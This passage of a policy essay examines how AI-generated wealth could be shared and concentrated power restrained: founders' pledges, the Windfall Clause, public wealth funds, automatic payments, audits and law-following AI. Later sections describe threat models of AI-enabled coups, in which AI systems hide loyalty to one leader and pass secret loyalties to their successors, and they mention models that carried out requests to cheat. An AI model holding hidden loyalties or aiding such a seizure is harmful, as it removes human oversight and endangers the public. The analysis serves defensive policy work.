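Anthropic's co-founders have made the largest recent pledge. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of them had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He had earlier promised to give away 10% of his. Employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic had committed to matching them. Amodei fears that AI will concentrate wealth enough to break society, and he thinks the rich are obliged to help prevent this. A controller with $100 trillion who kept an 80% pledge could give each of 10 billion people $8,000.

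Anthropic also tries to restrain its own shareholders. A trust whose members hold no shares in the company can elect most of its directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

Other promises have been weaker or shorter-lived. In 2024 Altman signed the Giving Pledge, which is not binding. Musk's xAI registered in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, which must consider the public good as well as profit. It had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported, and gave no public explanation.

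Public pressure can undo promises as well as enforce them. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that, after a public outcry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is backing out of the $50 million donation he and his wife promised to a political group that campaigns against strict AI regulation. This was a political donation, not charity, but it suggests that today's AI leaders still care what voters, customers and colleagues think.

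Zuckerberg and Chan promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. But a person can give away wealth without giving up control. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but casts about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. A controller of advanced AI could likewise give away 99% of its earnings and still decide every month whether to send the money.

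## Institutional safeguards

Under concentrated control, everyone else's welfare depends on what a controller wants, what he notices and whether he changes his mind. Safeguards take some decisions away from him, either by settling them in advance or by giving other people a say. Rules for sharing money will be of little use without rules about who commands the AI systems, because someone who commands all of them can stop paying.

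### A share fixed before anyone wins

A controller who always wants more money might still have to share it if he had signed a contract to do so before becoming rich. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies legally commit to donating part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The donation rate would rise in steps, like income tax, as a company's yearly profit grew relative to the output of the whole world.

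| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Part of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit, or about $49 each for 10 billion people. If the company made $100 trillion instead, it would owe about $41 trillion, or $4,100 each. The Clause would come close to supporting everyone only if one company took a large part of the world's income, which is the situation assumed in the hopeful argument.

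O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign an agreement to share the gains before any of them is close to winning. If the head of an AI company thinks he has a one in ten chance of ending up in control, a rule that makes the winner share would cost him money in that one case and protect him, his family and his colleagues in the other nine. Once he has won, the rule would only cost him money.

Signing early is also cheaper. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Because the payments were distant and unlikely, they put the expected cost at about $650 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year. American company directors must act in the company's interest, but courts allow corporate gifts and judge them by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and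 colleagues compare the Clause to share options, such as those Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5 billion.

The same promise would be far more expensive now. Suppose a company in 2026 has a 10% chance of owing that sum every year from 2036. At the same 10% discount rate, the expected cost has a present value of roughly $300 billion. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company of that size would be committing about a fifth of its value, which its directors would be unlikely to consider a small gift.

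A company's early promise can still fail if the company can cancel it, as OpenAI did with its profit cap. The Windfall Clause would need someone outside the company with the right and the money to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that companies might escape it through loopholes or clever accounting, and that careful drafting would not stop a company that deliberately broke its word.

Companies can't cancel a tax, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing windfalls might be better. They argue that persuading a few companies is easier than persuading a political majority, and that a tax would probably help only the country that collected it. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the Clause as a middle way because of concern that taxes may be inadequate if the leading AI companies earn monopoly profits.

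The record of taxing oil profits is mixed. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, and companies still drill there. The European Union's 2022 emergency levy on excess fossil-fuel profits had a minimum rate of 33%. Addis Tax Initiative's *Beyond the Boom* notes that governments since the First World War have set far higher rates without undermining production, and cites Norway as a lasting example. According to Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026), the EU levy was workable but may have missed part of the windfall. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025) estimate that about 17% of the windfall profits of oil, gas and mining companies between 2016 and 2023 ended up in tax-haven affiliates. AI profits may be harder to tax because software, unlike an oil field, can move abroad.

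Profit may also be the wrong thing to measure. A controller who no longer needed customers could have his machines build him a colony on Mars without selling anything, and would owe nothing under the Clause. A rule that claimed a share of computing power or of the machines' output would cover this case, though nobody has much experience running one.

### Public funds and dividends

A public wealth fund gives people a share of the assets instead of a claim on a company's profits. Fortune (2026) reports that 67 countries have such funds. Alaska's shows why it matters when a fund is set up. Oil companies paid the state $900 million for drilling rights in 1969, and politicians spent most of it within a few years. In 1976, a year before the main pipeline opened, voters changed the constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties would go into a fund whose capital politicians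 cannot spend. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that the fund's dividends kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, which is why a governor was able to halve it.

Politicians and AI companies have proposed similar funds for AI. In March 2025 Lee Jae-myung, who became South Korea's president that June, suggested that the public own 30% of any Korean company that came to rival Nvidia. Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas in October 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for a fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would pay its returns directly to American citizens. OpenAI calls its ideas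 "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

By the summer of 2026, Altman had reportedly suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to an American fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*), and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to take 50% of the shares of the largest AI companies through a one-off tax. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's value at $7 trillion, enough for a 5% yearly dividend of more than $1,000 per American. The table compares both plans with the Windfall Clause, assuming that one company pays out all its profit and that world output is $268 trillion.

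| Company's yearly profit | Owed under the Windfall Clause | Paid to a 5% owner | Paid to a 50% owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $7 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| $5 trillion | $488 billion | $250 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $41 trillion | $5 trillion | $50 trillion |

A 5% stake pays more than the Clause at first but far less if one company comes to dominate. The stakes would also belong to Americans. If Sanders's $350 billion a year were instead shared among everyone in the world, each person would get about $42 a year.

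No law yet provides for a public stake of this kind, a point Stan (2026) makes about President Trump's plan in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect a compulsory 50% stake to drive AI companies abroad. Leaving would be harder for companies that depend on American customers, power stations and chips, but a tax agreed by several countries would be a better way to deal with the threat. A writer in The Fulcrum objects that Altman's single gift would run out after ten years, unlike Norway's fund, which replenishes itself. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want a government shareholder as protection against regulation. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money by restraining it, a conflict of interest that Abdullahi (2026) also raises in *OpenAI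 Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

### Payments that arrive without a decision

If help goes out automatically, a controller who avoids learning who needs it can do less damage. From July to December 2021, the US tax office sent monthly payments to about 36 million families with children. Most had not applied, because the office already had their tax returns. By the Census Bureau's broader measure, child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021. Congress then let the scheme lapse, and child poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022, though other pandemic aid ended too. Many of the poorest families had missed out because they earned so little that they weren't required to file a tax return and had to sign up. Automatic payment therefore needs a register that includes everybody. The money must also reach people without a further step, unlike opt-out organ donation, where doctors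 still have to ask the family.

To address job losses from AI, OpenAI has proposed that unemployment benefits and wage insurance rise automatically when measures of job loss pass preset thresholds and shrink again when conditions improve, according to The Next Web. Nobody would have to notice the crisis or vote on a response, but whoever produced the job figures could delay the payments by altering the figures.

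Someone must also be able to stop payments, for instance if fraudsters are taking them. The rule for stopping could be much stricter than the rule for continuing. Suppose three officials from different institutions each have an independent 20% chance of wanting to end everyone's payments. The chance that the payments end is 49% if any one official can end them, but 0.8% if all three must agree.

Compulsory reporting makes it harder to stay ignorant. In the early 1990s, Ugandan schools received only about a fifth of the grants the government meant for them, because local officials kept the rest. The government then published the amounts in newspapers so that parents could check, and by 2001 schools were getting about 80%. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson credited much of the change to the newspapers, though Paul Hubbard noted that other reforms happened at the same time. Timothy Besley and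 Robin Burgess found that Indian state governments responded more to crop failures and floods where more people read newspapers.

In both countries, readers could act on what they learned. A controller can ignore a report that only he receives, so monitors should also report to legislators, courts and the public. They need their own sources too. From 2007 Argentina's government interfered with its statistics office, which then reported inflation of under 10% a year. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarkets' websites and found that inflation was more than twice as high. If the AI systems that distributed the aid also wrote the only reports on it, nobody could check those reports as Cavallo checked the official figures.

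### Including people outside the group

The simplest protection against favouritism is to pay everyone the same amount, as Alaska does for its residents. Universal schemes may also last longer, because richer people who benefit from them defend them. Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme found in 1998 that rich countries with universal benefits reduced poverty more than those that aimed benefits at the poor, though later researchers found a weaker link between universal benefits and poverty reduction. If AI made a few people immensely rich, paying them too would waste only a trivial share of the money.

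Recipients are safer if they can vote on who pays them. Grant Miller (2008) compared American states, which gave women the vote at different times. Soon after a state did so, politicians spent more on local public health, and child deaths fell by 8% to 15%. Mothers had cared about their children before, but had lacked the power to make politicians act.

Legal standing, the right to bring a case before a court, helps people who are too few to win a vote. Around 2000, a drug company offered South Africa a free five-year supply of nevirapine, which reduces the risk that a mother will pass HIV to her baby. The government allowed it at only 18 pilot sites, partly because it doubted the drug's safety. Campaigners sued, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make the drug generally available in public hospitals and clinics. The government had restricted the drug even though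 it was free, and patients got it because a court could overrule ministers.

Foreigners usually have no vote or standing in the country that controls a technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. A country that hosts some of these facilities could bargain on behalf of its citizens.

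Treaties alone have a mixed record. Governments agreed to share seabed minerals when mining them was a distant prospect. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention added a payment schedule for minerals from the outer continental shelf. A state pays nothing for a site's first five years of production, then 1% of the output's value, rising by a percentage point a year to 7%. Nearly every country has joined the convention, but the United States, the most powerful, has not and so remains free to act alone. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters.

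### Dividing command of the systems

A promise to share is safest when nobody can seize the AI systems that earn the money. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) attributes the danger of a coup to three changes: AI workers can be loyal to one leader, they can hide that loyalty, and a few insiders can keep the strongest capabilities to themselves. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough military systems to stage a coup. It also recommends that companies share their capabilities with several independent parties and maintain security that holds even against their own senior executives.

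Armed forces already require at least two people to launch a nuclear missile. Divided power also ended martial law in South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The head of the special forces later said he had been ordered to drag lawmakers out but had not done so because the order was illegal. Yoon lifted martial law within about six hours of declaring it, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Stopping him required a parliament, a court and soldiers willing to hesitate, and robots loyal to him would have followed his orders.

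Dividing command slows the response to a real emergency, and using several suppliers increases the number of companies from which somebody could steal dangerous systems. Forethought accepts that some centralisation might be necessary to reduce other risks, and recommends designing any central project so that nobody could use it for a coup.

### Outside audits and the White House Accord

An audit lets outsiders check whether a company's claims are true. For advanced AI, the main claims are that the systems follow the published rules, that they have no hidden loyalty to anybody, and that nobody is using them in secret. Forethought wants auditors to examine the models and the data and code used to train them, and several independent groups to test whether the models follow their rules.

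Auditors can be more honest when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other auditors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

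The main American agreement on AI leaves that choice to the companies. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
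- an internal team that checks these controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. None of the four layers concerns the sharing of AI's benefits, or limits what a company's own head may order its systems to do. The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability,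 regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the risks. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Outside auditors who already know the companies' systems would be useful if a later law gave them the power to look for hidden loyalties.

### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refused. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, and three colleagues want to keep that check. Their paper *Law-Following AI* (2025) warns of "AI henchmen", systems that obey their users and break the law whenever it benefits those users. It proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without treating them as persons, and that developers train agents to refuse illegal orders. Governments could use only law-following agents for work such as policing.

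In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude never to help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It asks Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts or voters can check it, and whether they are acting openly.

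The hardest case to guard against is a company head who uses AI to build the next AI. Forethought describes how he could order loyal AI systems to build a secret loyalty to him into their successors, which would pass it on until one generation ran an army. Forethought therefore wants research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security. The company head would then need human engineers to do it, and any of them might tell the police.

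Training an AI to refuse harmful orders does not guarantee that it will. The older language models that Köbis and colleagues tested carried out most requests to cheat. Vague instructions make refusal less reliable. Forethought imagines military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without being told which comes first. Whoever controls the training can also train a model to stop refusing. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or retrain AI systems, so Claude may refuse an order but should not resist retraining that would make it obey. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since a model with bad values would be more dangerous if it resisted correction. But it means that refusal protects the public only while someone also prevents misuse of the training.

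A ruler could also change the law and then give orders that were legal. An AI system that judged legitimacy for itself could refuse those orders too, but it might then obstruct an elected government it had misjudged. And where no law entitles people to an income, an AI system could obey every law while running an economy in which they went hungry. Law-following AI makes the other safeguards harder to break, but legislators still have to create a legal right to receive help.

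### What must come first

Someone who already controls the strongest AI might ignore all these rules. He could dismiss the auditors, retrain the systems and refuse to pay under the Clause. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on his way to power, but argues that he could not remove some of them alone, such as government oversight or terms of use built into the technology. It also thinks that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, which the safeguards could prevent. This reply is convincing only while several people or institutions have real power to stop him, so the safeguards must be in place before AI becomes capable enough to take that power away.

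| Before this happens | These need to be in place | Because afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help someone seize power | Divided command, audits for hidden loyalties, several suppliers, systems that refuse illegal orders | He could remove them himself |
| One company or country is clearly ahead | Windfall commitments, taxes and agreements between countries | The leader would have little reason to sign |
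| AI takes away most wages | A register of everyone, a way to pay them, and a funded scheme | People would need money within weeks |

The size of the payments can be decided later, as long as people keep the power to change it. More distant questions, such as who should own other solar systems, can also wait, provided that nobody takes those systems first.

Slow institutions make the deadlines tighter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the American drug regulator took almost a month to hold a key meeting after the results of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The Illinois Supreme Court did not order the Pullman company to sell its town until four years after the strike. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, four years would bring forty years' worth of progress. By the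 time a court ruled on a case against a controller, he could be powerful enough to ignore it.

### A government strong enough to share

Most of these safeguards rely on a state that can tax AI companies, inspect them and pay everyone. That state might itself become the concentrated power. Malaysia's government set up the 1MDB fund in 2009 to develop the country, and officials and their associates stole about $4.5 billion from it, according to the US Justice Department. A Malaysian court jailed the former prime minister, Najib Razak, for his part, but only after voters had removed him from office in 2018.

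An AI fund could be more dangerous than 1MDB because it might give whoever controls it command of the AI systems as well as money. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would use the public's voting shares to block company decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the members from a list drawn up by both parties in Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. These are real checks, but a president who got around them would influence half the votes in every large AI company while also commanding the army.

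Norway's fund shows how a state can own a great deal of stock with little control over companies. It invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company. An AI fund could take non-voting shares and pay the income straight to citizens, so that politicians controlled neither the companies nor the money. But the public could not then use the fund to stop harmful decisions, as it could through Sanders's commission, so regulators and courts would need that power instead. Several funds in different countries would also be safer than one, because a single thief or dictator could not take them all.

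Everyone would depend on AI companies' goodwill if the government were too weak to tax the companies, and on the government's goodwill if it owned and commanded all the AI. The second danger is worse if the government also has an automated army, because a company head would usually still have to defeat the state before ruling. The limits on who may command the systems therefore have to apply to presidents as strictly as to company heads and be in force before the state takes its share.
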